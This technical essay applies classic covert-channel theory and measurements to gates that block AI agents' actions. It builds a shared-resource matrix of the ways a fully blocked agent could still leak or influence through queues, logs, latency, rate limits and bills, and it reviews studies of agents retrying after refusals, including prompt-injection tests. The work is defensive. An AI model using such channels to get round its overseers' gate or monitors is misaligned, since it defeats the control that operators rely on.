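Later writers use "covert" more broadly than Lampson did. In the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, which Gligor quotes, a covert channel is any channel that lets a program transfer information "in a manner that violates the system's security policy". A file lock can be a covert channel under this definition, although Lampson counted it as storage.

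Lampson then looks for rules that would confine any program. The program must first be memoryless, so that it cannot keep one customer's data and pass it to the program's owner when the owner next calls it. A memoryless program is confined if it is also totally isolated, meaning that it calls no other program. But total isolation is impractical, because even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the operating system.

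A weaker rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs if each is either confined too or trusted not to leak. For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson adds masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into them. To mask the bill, the customer would work out the price in advance from published terms, and the service could decline the job. To mask system load, the operating system would have to make the program behave as the customer specified, for example by slowing it down.

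An agent is not totally isolated even when the gate refuses its every action. Lampson defines a call as any transfer of control that the confined program causes, so each proposal is a call to the gate. Under the transitivity rule, the gate must then be either confined or trusted. It cannot be confined if it writes to a queue that other people read, so the operator has to trust it not to pass information on, which is a stronger requirement than trusting it to refuse actions.

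Lampson thought that a designer could block every channel after listing them all, since their number is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". The difficulty was making the list, because in a system of even moderate complexity, Lampson wrote, "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". The seven examples were all that Lampson had been able to think of.

### Why time is harder than storage

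Steven Lipner replied in 1975 with *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner observed that military access rules and confinement have a similar aim, which is to stop information from flowing to the wrong people. An operating system that applies those rules to every stored object should close the storage channels. Finding all the objects is difficult but possible.

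Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. But he wrote that closing Lampson's covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, *Confinement*, 2007). He thought closing it might be impossible where programs share physical resources.

One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own activity, so that it could not detect time spent waiting for another program. But Purdue University's slides also give Lipner's objection that users have a sense of time outside the system. The same objection applies to a gate. Even if a developer hid the time from every program on the machine, a colleague waiting for an answer could still time the delay with a watch.

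In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) do not accept that some channels must remain. They argue that many channels come from the way a system divides resources among its users, and that designers could divide resources differently if they gave up some efficiency. They would rather connect separate processors, each handling data of one security level, than make a single processor handle several levels safely. Their disagreement is about what designers should build, since they agree that the practical multilevel systems of their day contained many covert channels.

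### How analysts search for channels

The Defense Department's criteria required developers of more trusted systems to look for covert channels. Class B2 required a search for storage channels, B3 added timing channels, and A1, the highest class, required formal methods. Gligor wrote the 1993 guide to help developers meet these requirements.

Gligor represents a channel by a variable inside the trusted computing base, the operations one program can use to alter it, and the operations another program can use to view it. The analyst tries to find every such combination. The variable is often something nobody thinks of as data, such as the number of free disk blocks. Gligor distinguishes storage from timing channels only for consistency with the official criteria, and says that in theory they don't differ fundamentally. Both need something that one program alters and another senses, but a timing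 channel also needs a clock that both programs can refer to.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a channel because the channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, as Proctor and Neumann point out. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting about an experimental secure kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained that a high-clearance program could use up the disk quota and that a lower-clearance program could detect this. Millen had just finished proving that the kernel satisfied the standard model of military access rules. The proof could be correct even though the channel existed, because the model governs access to objects such as files, and a quota is easy to leave out of the list of objects.

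Analysts have used three main methods to search more systematically.

**Information-flow analysis** examines a specification or program one statement at a time. The statement `a := b` moves information from b to a. `if v = k then w := b else w := c` also moves information from v to w, because someone who sees w may learn whether v equals k. The analyst then tries to prove that no flow breaks the policy, which for secrecy means that no information moves from a more secret variable to a less secret one.

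A computer can do much of this work, and the method misses no flow in the text it analyses. But it produces many false alarms, partly because variables inside an operating system have no fixed level of secrecy. Gligor reports that an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system built by Honeywell, left 68 formulas unproved, of which only 14 corresponded to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

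The more serious gap is between the specification and the code. Much of SCOMP's code had no matching formal specification, including the code for auditing and performance monitoring. SCOMP's developers had considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but the variables in it could still provide storage channels. An action gate's queue and log also serve auditing and monitoring, so an analysis of only the rule for permitting actions would leave them out. Analysing source code avoids this gap, but one analysis of Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix operating system, took two programmer-years.

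**Noninterference analysis** tries to prove Goguen and Meseguer's property for the whole system, using conditions like Rushby's on single steps. It avoids the false alarms, but it needs a formal specification or source code, and Gligor considers it impractical to carry out by hand on a large system. It works better for programs that are meant to be isolated than for kernels with many shared variables, and a gate that serves several agents is more like the kernel. It also covers only what the analyst has modelled, and Proctor and Neumann say that formal methods tend to miss timing channels.

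**The shared resource matrix**, which Richard Kemmerer published in 1983, is the easiest of the three to apply to a system that has no formal specification. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. List the operations that programs can request and the resources that those operations share.
2. For each operation and resource, mark whether the operation reads the resource, modifies it, or both.
3. Add the indirect reads. If the system changes y according to the value of x, then anyone who can read y can learn something about x.
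4. Examine every resource that one party can modify and another can read. The result may be a permitted channel, a channel that yields no useful information, a channel from a program back to itself, or a potential covert channel.
5. For each potential channel, check whether it could arise in a realistic situation.

The matrix can be applied to informal descriptions, source code and hardware, but it misses anything the description leaves out. Gligor compares a matrix for three Secure Xenix variables, built from the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. The matrix can represent timing channels, but it doesn't particularly help the analyst find them.

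All three methods apply to integrity as well as secrecy. For a blocked agent, integrity is usually the greater concern, and it may be easier to violate. Leaking a document through a covert channel generally requires a second program to interpret the signal, while influence requires only a person or program that reacts. For example, if a company's servers automatically rent more capacity when a queue grows, an agent can cost the company money by lengthening the queue.

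### A matrix for the gate

Suppose a company runs the toy gate on a shared server, where it blocks one agent completely but still serves colleagues' programs. Besides its queue, the gate has a log and a single rate limit, which caps the total requests per minute from all users combined. The company pays for computing by usage. Under its policy, administrators may learn about the refused proposals, but the agent should affect nobody else.

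The table below condenses the matrix by listing the people and programs instead of individual operations. Latency is the time the gate takes to answer.

| Resource | Who can alter it | Who can observe it | Result under the company's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | The agent, and administrators who clear entries | Administrators, and a monitoring program that reads the length | Permitted for administrators, potential covert channel for the monitor |
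| Log | The agent and colleagues' programs | Administrators, and anyone else with access to the log's storage | Permitted for administrators, potential covert channel for the others |
| Latency | The agent and colleagues' programs | Anyone who sends the gate a request and has a clock | Potential covert channel |
| Rate limit | The agent and colleagues' programs | Any program whose request exceeds the shared limit | Potential covert channel |
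| Compute bill | The agent and colleagues' programs | Finance staff and the cloud provider | Potential covert channel |

Indirect reads add observers to the third column that a matrix of direct reads would miss. If the company installs the clean-up program, everyone who can see the temporary files becomes an observer of the queue. If a manager cancels a project because the bill is too high, everyone on the project becomes an observer of the bill.

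The last column depends on the policy. Gligor makes this point by comparing a policy that forbids all communication between two programs with one that allows it in one direction. Some channels that are covert under the first policy may be authorised under the second. If the company also allowed the monitor to know how many proposals the gate has refused, the queue would carry the same information but would no longer be a covert channel. An operator therefore has to write down who may learn what before anyone can say which rows are a problem.

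The rows also describe different types of channel. Gligor's examples from Secure Xenix include event-count channels, in which one program changes a resource's status and another can query that status, and resource-exhaustion channels, in which one program can use up something another needs. The queue length is an event-count channel, the rate limit is a resource-exhaustion channel, and latency is a timing channel. The bill is close to Lampson's legitimate channel because its purpose is to show people how much computing the company used.

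A developer could redesign the gate to have no queue or shared rate limit, but latency is harder to remove. Gligor calls a channel fundamental if it appears however the designers implement the security policy, and lists shared processors, memory and input/output hardware as causes. As long as the agent's proposals and a colleague's requests use the same hardware, some channel of this type will remain, although its capacity can vary enormously.

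Some potential channels turn out to be unusable. In Secure Xenix, starting a new process changed the table of open files, but not in a way that another program could use. The company's rate limit matters only if the agent can help to reach it. If the limit is 10,000 requests a minute, colleagues send 200 and the agent can send at most 50, no colleague will notice the agent's requests. The row for the rate limit should stay in the table anyway, because traffic may grow.

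How much each channel in the table matters also depends on what else the agent may do. Gligor argues that it makes little sense to worry about covert channels if a program can already release the same information through ordinary requests. If the agent could search the web freely, for example, protecting the queue length would add very little. When the gate refuses every action, the agent loses that easier route, and the channels in the table are much of what remains.

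*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) questions whether the older methods fit agents. A language model is opaque and non-deterministic, and its output is open-ended text, which is a good reason not to rely on an analysis of the agent. But to fill in the matrix, the analyst needs to know only what the agent can alter, and can assume that it might make any proposal at any time. The gate and the software around it are still ordinary code that somebody can read. Because of this assumption, the matrix doesn't show how likely an agent is to affect any of the resources.

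A table for a real server would certainly need more than five rows. The agent and its neighbours may also share a processor cache, a network connection, a disk and the model provider's machines. Each could have its own row, but Lampson's doubt applies to the longer table too.

### Lists written for AI agents

Designers of systems for agents have begun to publish lists of the channels they expect to remain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system that never gives an agent general access to files, programs or the network. The agent declares what its task requires before it starts, and the system creates only the interfaces that the declaration calls for. Even so, they write that covert channels "cannot be completely eliminated", and they name four that remain:

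- timing, meaning the intervals between the agent's calls
- size, meaning the length of an otherwise acceptable output
- presence, meaning whether the agent uses an interface at all
- content selection, meaning which of several acceptable summaries, phrasings or orderings the agent chooses

AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and Zhao and colleagues report no measurements of these channels. Their list, which groups channels by what the agent can vary, still complements the matrix, which groups them by what other people and programs can observe.

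All four apply to proposals that the gate refuses. Refusal doesn't change whether the agent made a proposal, when it arrived, how long it was or which words it used. How much of this reaches an observer depends on the resource. A log that stores the full text and time of every proposal preserves all four. The queue length shows only how many proposals the agent has made and, if the monitor reads it often, roughly when. Latency can reflect presence and timing, and also size if the gate takes longer to check longer proposals. The monthly bill is a single total, so it mostly reflects how much the agent did.

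Content selection is the hardest of the four to treat as a fault, because the agent has to choose some wording. Like Lampson's bill, it is an allowed channel, and the difficulty is that it may carry other information. If administrators are supposed to read the proposals, the company has permitted this channel.

The list in AgenticOS omits rate limits and billing. It mainly covers calls and outputs, although Zhao and colleagues address shared processor time elsewhere in the design by giving each agent fixed time slots. A developer who checked a gate against only this list could easily miss the rate limit and the bill.

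*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes improvements to the CaMeL defence, discusses leaks through errors and timing. A refusal can also leak information, as the blocked retries in CaMeL do. If the gate refuses payments above a confidential limit, the agent can infer from each answer whether the limit is above or below the amount it proposed. This information flows from the gate to the agent, the opposite direction from the rows in the table. A gate that refuses everything reveals nothing through its answers, because they are always the same, but the time it takes to answer may still vary with the confidential data it checks.

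## Can the remaining channels be measured, limited or closed?

An operator can calculate an upper limit on the capacity of many channels in the gate's table, and can reduce the capacity of most of them. Capacity is the standard measure of a channel: the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, in bits per second or bits per use. Closing a channel completely is harder, and usually slows the system, uses more computing power or removes information that administrators want.

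### How much a refusal can carry

Suppose an observer can distinguish N different outcomes each time the gate refuses a proposal. Let X be what the agent does and Y be what the observer sees. Y cannot give more information about X than there is uncertainty in Y itself, and Y has only N possible values:

I(X; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X, and the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty in Y. The capacity per use is the largest I(X; Y) that any agent behaviour could produce, so it is also at most log₂ N. With eight outcomes, the limit is 3 bits per refusal. A defender can calculate this limit without knowing how an agent might exploit the channel.

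The defender also has to count the absence of a refusal as an outcome, because an observer may learn something from it. Counting the possible outcomes per interval is often easier. Suppose a monitoring program reads the toy gate's queue length once a minute, and the gate discards any proposals after the agent's first three in that minute. Each reading has four possible results, growth of 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Sixty readings reveal at most 120 bits per hour, or about 0.03 bits per second.

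Noise reduces a channel's capacity, from 1 bit per reading to about 0.53 if an observer randomly misreads a yes-or-no signal 10% of the time. Gligor nevertheless advises analysts to assume no noise or delay when they calculate a channel's maximum bandwidth. Other running programs can reduce the bandwidth by up to about 75%, but an attacker may find the system idle.

Some outcomes also take longer to produce than others. For these cases Gligor gives a method that Millen based on Claude Shannon's information theory:

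C = lim log₂ N(t) / t, as t grows without limit

N(t) is the number of different messages that take exactly time t. In the queue example, an hour allows 4⁶⁰ different sequences of readings, and log₂ 4⁶⁰ is again 120. The method gave about 48 bits per second for a channel in Secure Xenix that depended on whether a system table was full.

If an observer can watch several channels at once, Gligor's simplest estimate of their combined bandwidth is the sum of their individual bandwidths. Ten channels of 0.9 bits per second could together carry 9 bits per second. The US government's criteria did not require developers to consider such combinations, but Gligor recommends that operators do so when they assess the threat to a particular system.

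### What counts as a low rate

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book, gives three figures:

- A bandwidth above 100 bits per second is high.
- A bandwidth below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Administrators should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, wherever possible.

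A channel of 0.5 bits per second is therefore acceptable, but administrators should still be able to see whether anyone is using it. The chapter allows low-bandwidth channels because removing them can be expensive and can slow the system for legitimate users.

The figure of 100 bits per second came from the speed of computer terminals. According to the chapter, nobody should call a system secure if it can leak information as fast as a common device normally prints it. Millen identifies the device as the ASR-33 teletype and notes that few remained by the time of his review, while some hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second. He also stresses that the figures were only ever guidelines.

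Even an acceptable rate can be too high for a short secret. Millen notes that a 512-bit encryption key would leak in less than nine minutes at 1 bit per second. The queue in the example above runs at one-thirtieth of that rate, which is below the Orange Book's threshold for auditing, but it could still leak a 128-bit key in 64 minutes. Over a year it could leak about 130 kilobytes, enough for a list of several thousand names.

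One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a company automatically rents more computing power when its server queue grows. Channel capacity limits how much an observer can learn, but not how large the effects of the observer's reaction can be. An operator worried about influence therefore has to look at what each observer does with the information as well as how fast the observer receives it.

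### Proving that storage channels are absent

The strongest published result of this kind is for the seL4 operating-system kernel. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved a form of intransitive noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the kernel. The kernel divides a computer into partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. The theorem covers storage channels and assumes that all the software in the partitions is malicious, works together and knows the code of the whole system, but has no access to the private contents of other partitions.

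The proof has three main parts:

1. An earlier project had proved that the C code behaves as an abstract specification says it should. That took about 25 person-years.
2. Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for the specification, which is much simpler than the code.
3. They then carried the result over to the code, using the fact that everything the code can do is something the specification allows.

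The last part needs care because removing some of a system's possible runs can create a leak, as Clarkson and Schneider showed. If the specification left open a choice that users could see, the code might base that choice on a secret. Murray and colleagues therefore removed every such choice from the specification. The whole effort took about 51 person-months. A proof assistant, which is a program that checks each logical step, verified the result.

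The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code work correctly.
- The operator has set up the partitions to match the policy.
- The computer runs on a single processor, and its devices cannot write directly to memory.
- The kernel disables all interrupts except the timer's, so programs have to keep checking whether a device needs attention.
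- No partition can destroy a communication link to another partition.

Murray and colleagues added the last assumption after finding a channel that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years, and that ordinary testing might never have revealed. The kernel deletes an object only when the last reference to it disappears, so one partition could detect whether another still held a reference.

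An operator could put the agent, the gate and everyone else's programs in separate partitions, and allow information to flow only from the agent to the gate and from the gate to the world. The theorem would then rule out storage channels that bypass the gate, but not those that pass through it. The agent's software would not need rewriting, because a partition can hold a whole copy of Linux.

The theorem also excludes timing. Its hardware model omits caches and the exact duration of operations. Murray and colleagues knew of timing channels in the kernel. For example, a partition could overrun its allotted time by making a kernel request just before its turn ended. They argued that nobody could fully remove timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that operators should reduce them according to the risk.

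### Measuring timing channels on seL4

For *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) collected about 2,000 hours of observations to measure the size of some of these channels. Their main example was the processor cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. When two programs take turns on a processor, one can slow the other down by pushing its data out of the cache.

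The two countermeasures tested were instruction-based scheduling and cache colouring. Instruction-based scheduling ends each program's turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so the program cannot use its turns as a clock. Cache colouring gives each partition its own part of the larger cache. The table shows the remaining bandwidth in bits per second.

| Processor and year of release | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
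|---|---|---|---|
| Freescale iMX.31 (2005) | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 (2007) | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| TI DM3730 (2010) | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Samsung Exynos4412 (2012) | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Without a countermeasure, bandwidth on all four processors was far above the Orange Book's high-bandwidth threshold. Cache colouring brought it below the threshold on all four, but not below 1 bit per second on any of them. On the Intel processor, an improved version with turns half as long left a bandwidth of 120 bits per second. Both methods worked best on simpler processors, because complex ones have more undocumented behaviour and report events less precisely.

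On the Samsung processor, clearing another small memory at each change of partition reduced the remaining bandwidth only from 27 to 25 bits per second. Cock and colleagues could not find what caused the rest of the leak. At 25 bits per second, a 1,024-bit key would leak in about 41 seconds.

These rates assume a sender that is trying to communicate. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) note in *Time Protection* that accidental leaks through the same mechanism are generally orders of magnitude slower. An agent that is not trying to use the channel would therefore reveal much less, but an operator rarely has grounds to assume that the agent is not trying.

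Measuring a small channel is also slow. Random variation makes even a closed channel appear to carry some information, so Cock and colleagues simulated 1,000 closed channels for each case and treated a test as inconclusive unless the measured bandwidth was higher than all of them. The 27-bit result took about 200 hours of observations. Detecting a channel of 10 bits per second on that processor would take nearly 900 hours, by their estimate of the samples required. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so testing down to the Orange Book's 1 bit per second would take about a year.

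Cock and colleagues also timed a server's replies over a network, which is closer to what a colleague waiting for a gate would see. The server's processing times for two kinds of encrypted packet differed by about 10 microseconds. An attacker on an adjacent machine could tell which kind the server had received almost every time. Over a 12,000-kilometre connection from Oregon to the server in Sydney, the attacker still guessed correctly about 62% of the time from a single reply, compared with 50% by chance.

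### Time protection

Ge and colleagues argue that operating systems should protect time as they already protect memory. They define time protection as a set of mechanisms that together stop the activity of one security domain from affecting how fast another runs. A domain here is a group of programs that the system isolates from others, like a partition in seL4. They set five requirements:

- When domains take turns on a processor core, the system clears the core's caches and similar records at each switch.
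- Each domain has its own copy of the operating system's code and, as far as possible, its data.
- Access to any data that the domains still share is predictable enough not to leak information.
- Clearing the caches always takes the same time, because otherwise the delay would reveal how much the previous domain had changed.
- The system disables or divides up all interrupts except the one that ends each turn.

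Ge and colleagues implemented this design in seL4 and found it effective within the limits of the hardware. One limit is that processor cores share a connection to memory, and mainstream processors could not strictly divide its bandwidth between domains. The design can therefore prevent deliberate communication only if one domain runs at a time, which leaves much of the computing power idle on a machine with several cores.

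*Time Protection*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, states that complete time protection is impossible on current hardware. The group wants processor makers to guarantee that software can clear or divide every shared resource that affects timing. Its partners have built an instruction that clears a core's state on RISC-V, an open processor design, and a RISC-V task group is considering it for the standard. The group is more hopeful than Murray and colleagues were in 2013, but its plan depends on companies making new processors.

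The proof is also unfinished. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported in September that the group was still proving a central property of seL4's abstract specification. The group had switched approaches because its original one caused more than 685 breakages in existing proofs.

Sison also described how sending data in one direction can leak information back to the sender. If two domains share memory, reading it can change the cache in a way that the writer can detect. Copying the data between separate areas of memory removed this channel in tests, but added about 19–34% to the time per page (a fixed-size block of memory). An agent that sends proposals to a gate through shared memory would have the same problem, because it might learn when the gate reads them.

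### Countermeasures for a gate

Some of these methods also work in the gate's own software, where they are much easier to apply.

**Padding and fixed release times** make every answer take the same time. Suppose a gate's checks take a median of 53 milliseconds, as Uchibeke's did, and never more than 200. If the gate holds every answer until 200 milliseconds have passed, the waiting time no longer depends on the proposal, but a typical answer takes almost four times as long. Cock and colleagues tested a similar delay on their server. It reduced an adjacent attacker's success to 57%, compared with 62% for code written to run in constant time, and added 1.7% to the processor's load instead of 10%. But in a test where the server had no other work to do while it waited, it began losing packets at 1,400 per second instead of 3,000.

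The gate has to reserve separate time slots to keep the agent's requests from holding up a colleague's, because a fixed delay does not stop one request from waiting behind another. If the agent and nine other users each have a tenth of the gate's time, the agent cannot slow anyone else down, but its slot goes unused when it has nothing to propose.

Adding random delays is easier, and systems have long used it. Millen describes "fuzzy time", which makes a computer's clock slightly unreliable. But the noise needed grows without limit as the target capacity approaches zero. Cock and colleagues found that cutting a channel's capacity by more than a factor of ten this way would severely slow the whole system.

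**Rate limits** reduce how often the agent can affect anything. If the gate queues at most one proposal an hour and the monitor reads the queue once an hour, the only possible outcomes are a proposal or no proposal, so the limit is 1 bit per hour. If the monitor reads the queue every minute, it also detects the minute in which the proposal arrived, which makes 61 possible outcomes, or almost 6 bits per hour. The agent needs its own limit, because a limit shared with colleagues is itself a channel. The drawback is that the agent can do very little, which matters less if the gate refuses everything anyway.

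**Fixed formats** restrict what each record can contain, much as Lampson's masking rule would. If the gate records only one of eight reason codes, in entries of equal length, each entry's content carries at most 3 bits. A written explanation can carry far more. However, the administrator loses the details of what the agent proposed, which may be the main reason for keeping the record. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also recommends a fixed format for tool results, with the same structure and timing for errors and successes.

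**Partitioning hardware** can mean dividing a cache or buying a separate computer for the agent and its gate. The Samsung processor's larger cache can be divided into only 16 parts, and each domain gets less of it as the number of domains grows. A separate computer removes competition for the processor, memory and disk. The queue and the network connection remain as channels because administrators still need to receive the refusals.

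### Measurements on agents' messages

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (May 2026) tests several of these countermeasures on the messages that agents send. Its author, Alfredo Metere, works for Enclawed, the company behind the monitor. Metere built fifteen test channels in text, images, sound and message timing, sent random bits through each and measured how much information a receiver could recover.

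With every defence switched on, the measured information fell to zero for fourteen of the fifteen channels. The remaining channel used the average brightness of images, which the monitor cannot set to a single level without ruining the images. The monitor instead rounds brightness to one of B levels, so each image's brightness can carry at most log₂ B bits, or 3 bits at the default of eight levels.

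The default settings were much weaker for text, with an average reduction of 60.2%. Four text channels still carried everything, although the monitor flagged them in every trial. Metere chose these defaults to avoid altering legitimate messages. Rounding the times at which messages are sent left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Sending messages at a constant rate reduced the measured information to zero, but it delays them, so it is not the default either.

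A result of zero means that the test receivers recovered nothing. It does not prove that the capacity is zero, because capacity is the maximum over every possible method and Metere tested only fifteen. The log₂ B limit is stronger evidence about the one channel it covers, because it holds whatever method the sender uses.

Metere acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. It can do the same by choosing whether to make a proposal, if the observer can tell whether it made one. The agent can leak another bit at each opportunity, so an observer who checks once a minute could receive 60 bits an hour. A gate could hide the agent's choice by adding one identical entry to its queue every minute, whatever the agent did, but administrators could then learn nothing about the agent from the queue.

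Outsiders who cannot read a message can still learn about it from its timing and size. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft studied encrypted traffic between users and 28 language models. From packet size and timing alone, they could identify conversations on a chosen topic, often scoring above 98% on a measure that combines missed conversations and false alarms. In a simulation with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic, they identified 5–20% of the target conversations for many of the models with no false alarms. Padding the packets, grouping pieces of text together and adding dummy packets each made identification less accurate, but none prevented it completely.

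Many agents run on a model provider's servers, so their proposals cross a network in the same way. An action gate in the developer's application cannot prevent this leak, because an eavesdropper can observe the traffic before the gate receives the proposal.

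## How does a refusal affect what the agent does next?

A refusal is also an input to the agent. The agent's next proposal can depend on the reason the gate gives, on the bare fact of the refusal and on how long the answer took. Most developers create this feedback on purpose:

With feedback: proposal → gate → refusal and reason → agent → next proposal → gate → …

One-way: proposal → gate

A one-way gate has to return nothing for permitted actions as well, because otherwise the agent could infer a refusal from silence. Girrens and Wang's SPA comes close to this design, since its planning model never receives the result of the check on its plan. An agent that works step by step cannot use such a gate, because it needs the result of each permitted call to choose the next one.

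*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, uses a typical loop. If the guardrail blocks an action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same computer state, up to a fixed number of retries. A diff of the computer's state between the two proposals would be empty, but the agent's context now contains the explanation.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) compares denials that include an explanation with bare denials across five models. Agents that received only a denial often repeated the same call. With explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents also met the missing requirement and reissued the call, for example after getting the user's confirmation, for 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5% (p = 0.02). Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). *StepGuard* (2026) describes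 an intermediate approach, in which the agent receives a generic request to reconsider but not the guard's reasoning.

### Why runs without a gate are a poor guide

A developer who is about to install a gate may have records of the agent working without one. The developer can use these records to count the proposals that the gate would have refused, but not to find out what the agent would have proposed after a refusal.

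Ray's theorem about enforceable policies leaves out retries and memory, but the second part of the same paper includes them. The state of the system now contains the agent's memory, and the next state can depend on whether the gate allowed or blocked the last proposal. Ray compares two systems, A and B, in which the agent makes two proposals:

1. In both systems, the first proposal breaks the rules with probability q.
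2. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is harmless in both systems.
3. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the second is harmless in A but breaks the rules with probability p in B.

Records made without a gate look the same for both systems. Suppose the judge, the model that scores each proposal's risk, gives every proposal the same score, and the operator will accept no violations. The gate must then block the first proposal in both systems, but it must block the second only in B. On average it blocks 1 − q harmless proposals per run in A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) in B. If q is 0.1 and p is 0.5, that is 0.9 in A and 1.4 in B. The developer cannot determine which figure to expect from the ungated records and the judge's scores.

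Ray also gives an example in which a gate benefits from remembering what it refused. The agent's first proposal scores high 40% of the time. It is a violation with probability 0.8 if it scores high and 0.2 if it scores low. If the gate allows it, the run ends. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets the same low score. The second proposal is a violation with probability 0.6 if the first scored high and 0.02 if the first scored low.

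A gate that blocks only high scores stops an average of 0.08 harmless proposals per run, but it lets a violation through in 36% of runs. Two-thirds of those violations are second proposals, made after a refusal. To keep the risk to 5%, a gate that uses the first score when judging the second proposal has to block an average of 0.551 harmless proposals per run. The average rises to 0.863 for a gate that uses only the current score and whether this is the first or second proposal, and to 1.137 for a gate with one fixed threshold. Ray chose these probabilities for illustration, so they can't be used to estimate how large the gap between these gates is for real agents.

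Ray tested a real agent by running a small open model on AgentDojo tasks with hidden instructions, with 949 runs per condition. The two gates used different judges and thresholds. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | No gate | Stricter gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45, or 4.7% (3.6–6.3%) | 4, or 0.4% (0.2–1.1%) | 30, or 3.2% (2.2–4.5%) |
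| Tasks completed | 25.4% (22.7–28.3%) | 18.0% (15.7–20.6%) | 24.3% (21.7–27.2%) |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, but the lighter gate's effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the stricter gate cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then reran the 389 cases from the other three groups of tasks and compared gated and ungated runs of each case. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it (p = 0.0000024). With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22 (p = 0.40).

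Ray concludes that the gates created some attacks by diverting the agent onto a different path. This is plausible, but the agent's behavior also varied between runs of the same case. Without any gate, attacks succeeded in 45 of these 389 cases in the first run and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed for reasons other than a gate. Comparing pairs of ungated runs would show how many of the 5 or 22 to expect by chance.

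### Inputs that respond to outputs

Wittbold and Johnson described the same problem in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* (1990). Their example system keeps every input secret but still lets a user send information to an observer. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong explain in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* that this is possible because the user can choose each input after seeing earlier outputs.

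*Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* (Clark and Hunt, 2008) illustrates this with two programs that differ only in the order of two lines. Each program picks a random bit, takes a bit from the user and shows the observer a combination of the two. The first program shows the user the random bit after taking the input, and the second shows it before. In both, anything the observer sees is consistent with every input the user could have given, so a check based on fixed inputs passes both programs. But in the second program, the user can choose an input based on the random bit and so affect what the observer sees.

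The user may do this without meaning to. In an example that Clark and Hunt credit to David Sands, a website gives a shopper a "special offer" code to enter later. The code is her own encrypted card number. When she enters it, the site decrypts it and sends it to someone else.

Wittbold and Johnson's solution was to protect the user's strategy, which is the rule for choosing each input from everything the user has seen so far. In simplified notation, a system satisfies their condition, nondeducibility on strategies, if

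views(π₁) = views(π₂) for all strategies π₁ and π₂

Here views(π) is the set of everything the observer might see when the user follows strategy π. If the user is a blocked agent, it might stop after the first refusal, or it might ask for a smaller change each time. The observer's possible views must be the same under both strategies.

Clark and Hunt prove that fixed inputs are enough for deterministic systems, because a user could in principle predict every output. The earlier analysis of the toy gate is therefore still correct. But a gate that relies on a language model's random output, or a server whose scheduling varies unpredictably, may need the stronger condition.

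The stronger condition is also harder to check. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, studied finite systems whose users share a clock. In the worst case, checking the condition on fixed inputs takes memory that grows polynomially with the size of the system, while checking the condition on strategies takes exponential memory. A third condition, similar to Rushby's, applies to single steps, and any system that satisfies it also satisfies the other two. Checking it takes only polynomial time, but it rejects some systems that satisfy the condition on strategies.

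Anyone testing a gate with pairs of runs should therefore use a live agent that receives the refusals, because replaying a recorded list of proposals tests the gate only on fixed inputs.

### When "blocked" is not final

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines what agents do after a defence called AttriGuard blocks their proposals. In one test, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals that the user had not authorised, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to achieve what the user had authorised. It also blocked 9 authorised proposals, and the agent did not achieve the authorised result in any of those runs. The numbers are small, but they support the paper's conclusion that a block changes the state of a run but is not its final outcome.

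Some designs explicitly let the agent retry after a refusal. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent can revise a blocked call and try again up to a set limit, so the early refusals reject only that form of the call. After the limit, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the whole history, and the agent cannot proceed alone.

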